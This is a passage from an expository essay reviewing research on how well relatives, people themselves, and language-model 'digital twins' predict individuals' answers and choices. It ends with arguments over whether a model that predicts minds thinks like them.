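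Researchers can test relatives' guesses about patients' wishes while the patients can still answer for themselves. For example, *Substituted judgment* compared what chronically ill elderly patients said about wanting resuscitation with what their close relatives and doctors thought the patients would want. It covered both the patients' current health and the possibility that they developed progressive dementia.

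*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies of how well surrogates (the people who would decide for a patient) predict the patient's wishes. The studies included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 matched answers about 151 hypothetical situations. The surrogates were correct 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

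Tossing a coin would be right half the time on a question with two answers, which is too easy a standard for surrogates if most patients want the same thing. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, a surrogate who always said "refuse" would be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the particular patient. Some of the surrogates' mistakes may come from the patients, who might answer differently if asked again a month later.

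### Imagining and asking

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments to test whether imagining another person's perspective makes predictions about that person more accurate. They first described some of the tests to 336 people online, and about 68% expected that imagining the other person's perspective would help.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers by naming the emotions in photographs, telling real smiles from fake ones, or deciding whether somebody was lying. In one experiment, they correctly named the emotion in about 19 or 20 of 24 photographs of faces, when guessing at random among the four possible emotions would have given 6. Overall, participants told to imagine being the other person did slightly worse than those given no special instructions, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the difference wasn't consistent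 from one experiment to the next.

Couples and acquaintances took part in many of the next nine experiments, and imagining didn't reliably help there either. In one experiment, people predicted how a romantic partner or a stranger would rate 21 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris", on a seven-point scale. Random guessing would get 3 exactly right on average. Participants with no special instructions got 3.4 right for a stranger and 4.6 for their partner, but believed they had got about 8 and 13 right.

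In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's life with asking the partner questions. In each of 104 couples, one person predicted the other's answers to 20 such statements. Some predictors wrote for five minutes about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, and a third group used whatever method they liked. Random guessing would get about 2.9 of the 20 answers exactly right.

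| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average error, in points on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 4.9 | 1.46 |
| Imagined being the partner | 4.0 | 1.71 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 1.15 to 1.21 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.88 |

Those who asked about every statement still got fewer than half exactly right. They had heard their partner's opinions in words and had to guess which number the partner would choose, but on average they missed by less than one point. Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, because the statements were chosen so that a person's answer to one reveals little about the others. Something similar may explain why talking about treatment in advance didn't help the surrogates, since a general conversation about illness may not tell a daughter what her mother would want in a particular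 emergency.

The predictors judged their own accuracy poorly. Across all the groups, they thought they had got 13.7 answers right on average, but they had actually got 6.2. Those who had asked were much more accurate than the others but only slightly more confident.

These results don't refute simulation theory. Participants with no special instructions may already have been using their own minds as models, so the experiments tested only whether deliberately doing more of this helps. Trying harder to imagine someone's view doesn't supply new facts about them, and it can even lead people away from a good starting point. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming they agreed about everything. That fits Gordon's suggestion that people save effort by starting from their own view, though the couples apparently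 corrected it too often.

*Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people understand other minds, recommends asking people directly as the most widely effective way to understand them more accurately. Asking works because it reveals some of what a predictor can't observe about a person. But the person has to cooperate, and they can't report what they don't know.

### Forecasting oneself

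People typically think they are more generous and kind than their peers. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, tested whether this is because people overrate themselves or underrate others. In one study, 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale, and they predicted that 56% of their peers would. Only 43% of the students bought one.

The psychologist David Dunning reports similar results in *The paradox of knowing* (2013), a review of his own and others' research. In one study, students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In another, a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces, and the researchers recorded whether students helped pick them up.

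| Act | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Helping with the jigsaw pieces when alone | About 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping with the jigsaw pieces in a group of three | About 90% | 50% | 23% |

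Predictions about others were also too optimistic in all of these cases, but they were much closer. In the jigsaw study, students expected being in a group to reduce other people's helping by 22 percentage points, and the actual reduction was 27 points. They expected a group to have no effect on their own behaviour.

The daffodil study shows that people's forecasts about themselves can be little more accurate than those of an outsider who knows nothing about them. If everyone who bought a daffodil had predicted it, then the 43% who bought one and the 17% who had said they wouldn't were right, so at most 60% of the forecasts were correct. An outsider who predicted "no" for every student would have been right 57% of the time.

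Someone who says she will vote may be too optimistic and still be more likely to vote than someone who says he won't. Dunning therefore also tested how well forecasts distinguish people who are more likely to act from those who are less likely. In one study of voting, the correlation between people's forecasts about themselves and what they did was 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For forecasts by peers who had only five pieces of information about the person's view of the election, it was 0.48. The peers did almost as well by knowing something about the person's attitude, without her lifetime of experience of being herself.

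People who know someone well can predict that person's behaviour better than the person can. Dunning cites a study in which room-mates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' romances would last. People predicting their own exam results also give too much weight to the mark they are aiming for, but when predicting someone else's result they rely more on past marks, which are a better guide.

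The errors in the table all go in the same direction, which Saxe takes as a sign that people are applying a false theory. Dunning gives an explanation of this kind, that people know circumstances affect what others do but think their own intentions determine what they do themselves. If that is the cause, people could predict their own behavior better, with almost no extra thought, by asking what most people would do in the same situation.

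This bias may depend partly on culture. At a summer school in Mallorca, children predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later they had the chance to give some. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave on average about as many as they had predicted.

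Most of these studies also concern acts that people would be proud of, so they may not apply to neutral choices such as what to have for lunch. But they do show that being a person isn't enough to predict what that person will do. A student doesn't need a forecast to walk past the daffodil stall. When she made her forecast, she was not yet in the state or situation that would lead her to walk past, so she had to guess, as anyone else would, whether she would be in a hurry or short of money.

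People do have some advantages in knowing themselves. Dunning mentions private doubts and anxieties that others can't see. In *People represent their own mental states more distinctly than those of others* (2019), Thornton, Weaverdyck and colleagues tested whether people also make finer distinctions between their own states of mind than between other people's. In the first of four studies, people in a brain scanner considered which of two situations would produce more of each of 30 mental states, either in themselves or in someone very different from them. In brain regions that respond when people think about minds, the patterns of activity for different states were less alike when people thought about themselves than about the other person.

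A second scanning study found the same difference between oneself and a close friend or relative. In a third study, participants rated pairs of their own mental states as slightly less alike than pairs of other people's, but the difference between oneself and a close person was not statistically significant. Thornton and colleagues warn that a detailed picture of one's own mind isn't necessarily accurate, and may make people overestimate how well they know themselves. Someone who can tell her melancholy from her boredom may still not be able to predict whether either will keep her from voting.

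This helps explain why asking people worked so well for opinions. Someone can usually say whether they would like to live in Paris, because they only have to report an attitude they already have, but they have to predict their own behavior to say whether they will vote next week.

### Guessing the next word

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022, revised 2024), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested how well people guess the next word in someone else's English. They paid 60 people to play an online game that showed passages from web pages one token at a time. Players guessed each token, then saw the right answer before guessing the next.

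The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. On the same collection of text, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, got 56% right. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million adjustable numbers, did better than every player. The tokens came from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so random guesses would almost never be right. Always guessing a very common token, such as a comma, would be right perhaps a few per cent of the time.

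An earlier comparison gave a smaller gap. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues in which 50 people predicted the words of a podcast. Together they were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

One objection is that the people had hardly any practice at the task. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. But a model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so five hours is a weak test of what practice can do. The players also knew nothing about the writers. Someone who had studied one writer for years might predict that writer's work much better, as Kulveit suggested.

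Tokens are another handicap for the players, because many are parts of words that people wouldn't think of as units. The website stopped players from entering anything that wasn't a token, and Shlegeris and colleagues left out the 6.3% of questions that players couldn't have answered, such as those whose answer was a line break. When they looked only at tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because players found whole words easier or because the selection left out many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

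Guessing the most likely token is also not quite what pretraining rewards, since a model has to give a probability to every token. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore tried to estimate people's perplexity, which is

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{L}$$

where $L$ is the average log loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the predictor is as uncertain on average as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

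Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word, so the researchers asked people to compare two tokens at a time. Each of 54 participants saw a passage of up to 120 tokens and two possible next tokens. One had come next in the real text, and the small model GPT-2 had produced the other. The participant chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given token was the real one. This gives the ratio between the probabilities that the participant assigns to the two tokens. If $h(y \mid c)$ is a person's probability for the true token $y$ after the text $c$, then

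$$h(y \mid c) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

If the only possible words are "dog", "cat" and "bird", the true word is "dog", and a person thinks "cat" is half as likely as "dog" and "bird" a quarter as likely, the ratios add up to $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75$. The person's probability for "dog" is then $1/1.75$, or 57%, and the loss is 0.81 bits. For a real vocabulary, the researchers estimated the sum from a small sample of tokens to which GPT-2 assigned high probability, giving more weight to the less probable tokens in the sample.

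This method relies on several assumptions:

- Everyone has the same probabilities for the next token, so the researchers can combine answers from different people.
- Participants answer in the way that earns the highest expected score. Someone who thought GPT-2's tokens looked just like real ones could otherwise answer 50% every time, which would hide their own expectations. The researchers adjusted the scores to remove this incentive, but some participants found the scoring hard to understand.
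- A few tokens are enough to estimate the sum. Small samples tend to miss tokens that a person wrongly considers likely, which makes people look better than they are.

By this estimate, people predicted worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The result didn't change when the researchers used only the 84 questions, out of 120, in which the true token was a whole word. But the experiment partly measured how well people turn their expectations into probabilities. Someone who knows which word is more natural may still say 70% when 95% would be right. Shlegeris and colleagues accept this, and claim only reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high.

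Newer models predict text better than these, so the gap has probably grown. Even GPT-2, which wrote much less coherent text than people do, predicted text better than they did. Like the improvising rapper, a writer needs only one good way to continue, and may not know how often other writers would choose a different one.

This result separates the ability to write from the ability to predict what others write, but it doesn't show which takes more computation. GPT-Neo-125M uses about 250 million operations per prediction, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain is $10^{15}$ operations per second, four million times as many. Only part of the brain works on guessing a word, and training the model took far more computation than a single prediction does. Still, the players probably lost because they had never learned the statistics of web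 text in such detail, not because they lacked computing power. Their scores also don't measure how much computation the original writers used to choose their words.

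## How well machines predict particular people

A language model that predicts the next word of a web page better than people do has learned how writers in general behave. To predict a particular person, it also needs information about how that person differs from others. Researchers test this with digital twins, each a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would.

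### From an interview to a prediction

Researchers usually build and test a twin in these steps:

1. They ask a person many questions, in an interview or a survey.
2. They set some of her answers aside for the test.
3. They put the rest into a language model's prompt and instruct it to answer as she would.
4. They give the model a test question and compare its answer with hers.
5. Some weeks later they repeat the question to measure her retest consistency.

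Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used a voice program to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The program asked about their lives and views on society, and chose follow-up questions based on their answers. The researchers then tested whether AI simulations of the participants gave the same answers as the participants themselves on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

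An interview may contain the answer to a test question or only give the model a basis for inferring it. For example, if a woman mentions that she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no job, and so no supervisor. Park and colleagues left out test questions that overlapped too much with the interview, so that the twins couldn't copy the answers from it.

In the original 2024 results, the twins matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The data weren't public, so Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, built a public data set, Twin-2K-500. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and later repeated 88 of them. Twins of these people were about 72% accurate on questions from well-known judgement experiments, which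 was 88% of the participants' own retest accuracy.

Both results seem to show that a machine can predict a person's answers almost as well as she can repeat them when retested. This is impressive only if a predictor that knows nothing about her does much worse.

### Nineteen new studies

Famous experiments are a poor test because a model may have read about their results during training. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 further studies, many with new material, and 1,784 people took part. The researchers specified 164 outcomes in advance, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They gave each digital twin its human counterpart's answers to all the earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text.

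For each outcome, they measured accuracy as

$$1 - \frac{\text{average distance between the twin's answer and the person's}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated how strongly the twins' answers correlated with people's answers to the same question. To find out what the personal data contributed, they gave the same language model less information:

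| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All her earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record made twins no more accurate than 14 facts such as age, education and political party did. The difference of 0.002 was not statistically significant. (The model that knew nothing about the person still reached a correlation of 0.080, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

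Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, calculated that people who repeated the earlier Twin-2K-500 tasks had a retest accuracy of 0.816. The twins' 0.748 is 92% of that, but random answers already reach 77%. Measured from random answers, the twins cover

$$\frac{0.748 - 0.629}{0.816 - 0.629} \approx 64\%$$

of the distance to retest accuracy. The model that knows nothing about the person covers 56%. More than two hours of questions per person therefore took the model only about 8 percentage points further. These shares are rough, because the retest figure comes from other tasks.

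A predictor can also get fairly high accuracy by staying near the middle of the scale. If answers were spread evenly over the scale, random guessing would score 0.67, and always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75.

The higher correlation shows that the full record did help the twins tell people apart. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and answer 2 and 4. Twins that know only the demographics might answer 3 for both, so each is wrong by one point. Twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. Each is still wrong by one point, but their answers now show which person feels less in control.

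For that question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The gains were much smaller for most questions. A correlation of about 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*. The publisher's summary, in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, still describes the correlations as modest. The abstract on The Living Library gives the same average of 0.20.

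### Telling questions apart and telling people apart

Park and colleagues originally reported much higher correlations than this, but Peng and colleagues point out that the two groups calculated them differently. Park's group compared a twin's answers with one person's across many questions, while Peng's group compared answers to one question across many people.

A small invented example shows how much this matters. Three people rate three statements from 0 to 10, and a predictor that knows nothing about any of them gives the average answer every time:

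| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cara | Prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I enjoy music" | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| "I trust banks" | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| "I would like to move abroad" | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Across the three statements, the predictions correlate with Ann's answers at 0.97, with Ben's at 0.99 and with Cara's at 0.93. These correlations are high just because the predictions reflect that most people like music and don't want to move abroad. The predictor gives everyone the same number for any single statement, so its predictions can't be used to work out who trusts banks more.

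Something similar may explain the personality results in the 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' study. The predictions of twins that knew only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, but their average error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale was the same as that of a predictor that gave everyone the sample average.

Both kinds of correlation are useful. To find out which of ten products most people would prefer, a company needs a predictor that can distinguish between the products. A doctor who wants to know whether a particular patient would refuse an operation needs one that can distinguish between patients.

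### The average answer as a rival

Ahn and colleagues used the average answer as a serious rival to the twins. For each person and question, it predicts the average of what other participants said, so it has no information about the person but does require a survey of other people. They compared it with existing twins and simulated respondents in four data sets. They also removed each question's average from both the real and the predicted answers, and measured how well the rest matched:

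$$R^2 = \mathrm{Corr}^2\bigl(y_{pi} - \bar{y}_i,\; \hat{y}_{pi} - \bar{y}_i\bigr)$$

Here $y_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\hat{y}_{pi}$ is the predicted answer, and $\bar{y}_i$ is the average human answer. In the invented example, Ann's answer about trusting banks is one point below average, and a predictor gets credit only if it puts her below average too.

| Data and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Share of deviations explained |
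|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election surveys, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (data from 210 studies), Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the model in all four data sets. The accuracy measures differ between data sets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

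The models lost even though they had some information about each person. One likely reason is that they misestimate the average. In the 19 studies, the twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. A twin may correctly place Ann below average on trusting banks, but miss her answer by more than the human average does because it underestimates everyone's trust in banks. If so, researchers who have survey data from other people could improve a twin by correcting its averages.

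An earlier version of the paper gave lower figures, 3.05% for the 19 studies against a human benchmark of 53.6%. Although it reported on more than 400,000 people in total, the 3.05% comes from 1,728 participants, and the benchmark comes from the Twin-2K-500 participants who answered the same questions twice. The revised version's higher figure for the twins is at temperature zero, where the model gives its most probable answer. At higher temperatures it chooses more randomly among plausible answers, as an imitator might, which lowers its score as a predictor.

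The revised benchmark, 61.2%, is the highest score a predictor could reach with complete information about what is stable in each person. The correlation between people's first and second answers, after removing the averages, was 0.612. If each answer consists of a stable part and an unrelated random part, this means the stable part makes up 61.2% of the variation. People's own earlier answers score below the benchmark because they contain their own random part, so they explain only $0.612^2$, or about 37%, of the variation in their later answers. The twins' 5.3% on the same data set is about a seventh of that.

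That small share reflects real knowledge of the individuals. For the earlier version, Ahn and colleagues shuffled the twins among the participants of each study 10,000 times. Correctly matched twins explained 3.05% of the deviations, and the best shuffle explained 0.028%.

Language models that receive only demographic facts do no better against simple statistical models. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four language models on questions about American attitudes and on the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The strongest baselines were statistical models trained on real answers to predict how demographic groups usually respond. No language model predicted individuals more accurately than the best of these, and on the World Values Survey the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

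The language models also relied far too much on group membership. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in how much real Americans trusted banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Full records didn't correct this in the 19 studies. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from twins with full records differed on average by 0.13 from the demographic twins' answers and by 0.25 from the real people's.

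### Where rich records help

Park and colleagues' 2026 revision gives a more favourable result. It tests how well Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, predicts people's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions when given different kinds of information about them. A prediction counts as right only if it matches the person's answer exactly. The last column places each predictor on a scale from guessing the sample's most common answer to matching the participants' own consistency when retested.

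| Predictor | Exact matches | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Twin with answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% | 67% |
| The participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The best twins in this table reach 92% of retest consistency, the same percentage as the Columbia twins in the 19 studies. But the Columbia twins reached most of that consistency without any personal data, while these twins needed it. A twin given only demographic facts agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a twin given no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the twin agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the no-information twin 64% of the time.

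The topics probably explain much of the difference between the two projects. A person's views on religion or government are often related, so knowing her answers to some questions on the General Social Survey helps a lot in predicting her answers to others. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that the Twin-2K-500 model predicted people's deviations from the average much better on ten policy questions than on the rest. Knowing someone's personality scores and politics may be of little help in predicting whether she would share a particular article.

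The newer model is a less likely explanation. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat the best correlation they got from GPT-4.1, which was 0.232.

Rich records didn't improve predictions in economic games, in which participants divided or risked real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with only demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average, and twins with the interview and survey were off by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins tended to choose what would earn them the most money. People often don't do that, so Dennett's method of treating people as rational agents is poorly suited to these games.

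### Training on human choices

A twin's prompt describes the target, but researchers can also train the model itself on human behaviour. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on large amounts of data to predict human behaviour. Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1. They suggest that the cause may be Centaur's weaker underlying model, a version of Meta's Llama, or the way they presented the questions. Their test therefore provides little evidence about how well Centaur predicts behaviour in experiments like those it was trained on.

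Ahn and colleagues examined Socrates, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 170 of the studies in SocSci210, with the other 40 kept for testing. One version explained 7.57% of people's deviations in the training studies but only 0.73% in the new ones. Another explained 3.65% in the training studies and 1.83% in the new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no training on these studies, explained 1.77% in the new ones. Training apparently fitted Socrates to particular questions without making it better at telling people apart on new ones.

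Park and colleagues got a better result by training a model on other participants' answers to the test questions. Given interviews and surveys but without this training, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B was right 69.0% of the time. After training, it was right 75.2% of the time about people whose answers it hadn't seen. That is 79% of the way from the accuracy of guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. When trained with only demographic facts, the model was right 62.2% of the time.

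A much simpler program that used decision trees scored 72.6% on the same questions, nearly matching the 72.8% of Claude Opus 5.5. Unlike Claude, the program had been trained on other participants' data, from which it learned how demographic facts and answers to the rest of the survey relate to each question.

Training can also make a group of twins more like a group of people without improving the individual predictions. Twins' answers usually vary less than people's. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers made the twins' answers vary more, but the twins then captured less of how each person differed from the average on particular questions.

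In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) show why varied answers are a poor sign that a model is simulating distinct individuals. Simulated Democrats and Republicans tend to follow the party line on every issue. Researchers can reduce this by raising the model's temperature or adding life stories, but the simulated people then answer more randomly. On one model, their retest reliability (how consistently they answered the same questions again) fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Bang and colleagues' own method gives each simulated person stable opinions, which makes the group more realistic, but these opinions are invented and can't predict what any real member of the population will say.

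Even simulating a realistic group doesn't necessarily require a language model. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and scored how closely the simulated answers statistically resembled human ones. The best model scored 0.81. A standard statistical method that reproduces how common each answer is and which answers go together scored 0.82, using only other employees' data. The profiled employees' real answers scored 0.89.

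### What limits the twins

A twin may do badly because the person is inconsistent, because the record lacks the necessary facts, or because the model doesn't use them well. Existing results provide some evidence about each explanation.

Inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall. According to Ahn and colleagues, 38.8% of the variation in people's deviations from the average, on the Twin-2K-500 questions they used, didn't persist from one occasion to the next. This puts a limit on any predictor that knows only stable facts, though one that also knew the person's mood that day might do better. If the questions in the 19 studies were about as noisy, the average correlation of 0.197 would rise to only about

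$$\frac{0.197}{\sqrt{0.612}} \approx 0.25$$

if researchers could remove the randomness from people's answers. The twins would still be poor at telling people apart.

Missing facts seem to matter a lot. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answer to about one test question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on what people in general think. Predictions were also better with interviews and surveys together than with either alone, so each contained useful information that the other lacked.

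But more text doesn't always add useful facts. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the remaining fifth still gave about three-quarters of the improvement over using demographic facts. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

Ahn and colleagues divided what is stable about a person into a general tendency, such as giving high ratings to everything, and reactions to particular questions. The reactions made up 54.8% of the variation in deviations, and the general tendency only 6.4%. A person's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of the stable reactions, while the twin, which hadn't seen those answers, captured 10%. Similarly, asking about half the statements helped couples only on that half. But if nobody has ever asked the person a question, the twin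 has no earlier answer to use.

This comparison shows that the twins missed something predictable, but not whether their records contained it. In Park and colleagues' training experiment, Qwen received the same interviews and surveys before and after training, and improved by 6.2 percentage points. The records therefore contained clues that the untrained model had not used. It did not know how those clues relate to answers on each question, which it could learn from other people.

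General ability can make a model's predictions of a person worse. In the 19 studies, twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when their human counterparts didn't. In a new experiment, they also failed to reproduce people's tendency to keep a preselected option, but they showed it strongly in a famous one, probably because the model's training data included the result. To predict a person's wrong answers, a knowledgeable model has to infer what she doesn't know. This supports Yudkowsky's point that mistakes can be harder to predict than to make.

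A further experiment could separate the three explanations by testing several predictors on the same people, with new questions that each person answers several times:

| Result | What probably limits the twin |
|---|---|
| Another predictor does better with the same record | How the model uses the facts |
| The same model does better with new facts about the person | The record |
| The person's repeated answers differ from each other about as much as from the twin's | Her own inconsistency |

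The new questions matter because a predictor trained on the test questions may have learned about those questions instead of about people. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because if no predictor gets more from a record, the record may contain nothing more, or all the predictors may be missing the same clues.

The same approach would make a contest between twins and relatives more informative. A daughter and a twin could each predict which treatments her mother would accept, with the most common choice as a baseline. The daughter could then write down everything she knows that might matter, and the twin could predict again using her notes. If the twin then matched her accuracy, her advantage would have been information. If it didn't, she would either be better at using what she knows or know things about her mother that she can't put into words.

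## Whether a good predictor shares or contains the mind it predicts

A digital twin could match all of a woman's answers and still reach them by a process quite unlike hers, so a machine's accuracy in predicting people doesn't settle whether it thinks like them. A separate, moral question is whether a prediction could be so detailed that making it creates a mind that someone could wrong. The two questions can have different answers, because a computer that thinks nothing like the woman might run a copy of her brain as one step in its calculation.

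### The actress in the bar

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* (2025), published on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict all the drunks in one bar. She has to know them as individuals, just as a language model in pretraining has to predict particular writers rather than an average one. Parts of her brain may become good at acting drunk, but she doesn't get drunk, even if someone asks her to predict what one of the drunks would do and then act it out.

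Suppose someone keeps adjusting her brain in whatever way improves her predictions, much as training adjusts a network. An adjustment that made her drunk would make her thinking sloppy, and she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Her predictions would get worse, so the person adjusting her brain would learn to avoid that change. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a model that predicts people's accounts of psychedelic drugs to start working as if it were on drugs. A model in that state might expect an English speaker to continue in Chinese.

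People sometimes predict anger by becoming a little angry, as simulation theory suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this but think it works only because people have the same basic brain structure and can use their own brains as templates. A language model has no such template when training starts and has to learn to predict a wide variety of human minds from scratch. They don't think becoming angry first would be the most effective way for it to learn to predict anger. An efficient way to reason about a complicated event is often to track several possible outcomes instead of playing one through in detail. They add that even where playing one through is the best method, the simulation doesn't usually turn the predictor into the thing it predicts.

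They claim that learning to predict human mental states is no reason to expect similar states in the predictor. They don't rule out that a machine could have such states.

Drunkenness is a convenient example for them because alcohol affects the whole brain and makes nearly all mental work harder. Sharing other features of a mind doesn't hinder a predictor in this way. For example, someone who predicts Spanish speakers is better off knowing Spanish. The point about the shared brain is also strongest for an untrained network. By the end of training, the network may have developed some of the structure that people have in common, and the only way to find out is to look inside it.

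### Predicting sums by adding

Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is between the hopeful Simplicia and the gloomy Doomimir. Simplicia questions the argument by asking why the story about the bar doesn't also imply that a machine can predict the answers to arithmetic problems without doing any arithmetic.

Her example is modular arithmetic, which works like a clock face, so that ten plus five is three. Researchers have trained small networks on some of these sums, checked that they could do others, and worked out how they did it. One network places the numbers around a circle and uses trigonometry to count round it. Another finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock, 2 and 4 add up to 6, and so do 1 and 5, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 3. The pairs 8 and 10 and 7 and 11 also give 6, and their midpoints lie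 in the direction of 9. So if the midpoint falls on the line between 3 and 9, the answer is 6. (When the two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every such line. The network handles these cases with a second circle on which the same numbers are close together.)

Both networks add, but neither does it the way a schoolchild would. A machine that learns to predict the results of a process can therefore compute them by a different method than the process uses.

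Doomimir answers that knowing how to do arithmetic is all there is to arithmetic. But someone predicting the conversation in a bar needs to know what the drunks know in addition to everything she knows herself, and being drunk would only make it harder. He thinks a machine can likewise predict what nice people do without being nice.

This distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle the hard cases. Suppose a woman is annoyed with a waiter and works out a small tip. To predict the figure she writes down, a predictor has to do the same arithmetic. It also has to represent how annoyance changes what people tip, and it isn't obvious whether the best way to do this is with a fact about annoyed people or with a state that affects the predictor's own calculations as annoyance affects hers.

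Doomimir adds that messy tasks, unlike sums, have no single solution for a network to find. Simplicia replies with the example of word2vec and FastText, two programs that learned from different texts to represent words as lists of numbers. Their lists look completely different. But if one picks some words as reference points and describes every other word by its similarity to those, the two sets of descriptions look very much alike. She concludes that the way people use a language largely determines how a program will represent its words. That makes it more plausible that a network trained on human writing would end up with some human concepts, though two programs can represent words similarly without representing them as a brain does.

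Strange low-level machinery doesn't show that a system's reasoning is unlike a person's at the level where people describe their thoughts. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks the number of characters so far using positions on a spiral-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and it makes comparisons by rotating such curves. Typists aren't aware of doing anything like this, but people aren't aware of what their own neurons do. The essay also mentions research suggesting that the brain keeps track of places using equally odd geometry.

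### In order to predict, or by way of predicting

Christiano also expects models like GPT to think in ways very unlike humans. But in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, he asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or does that thinking by predicting a person's words, copying the steps people write down when they reason. The training score doesn't show which of these is happening.

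He suggests a test in which a model predicts how a news story will turn out, then predicts what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the imagined person's conclusions are better than the direct prediction, a significant part of the model's ability comes from learning to copy useful human steps. These steps lead to right answers in the model for the same reasons that they do in people.

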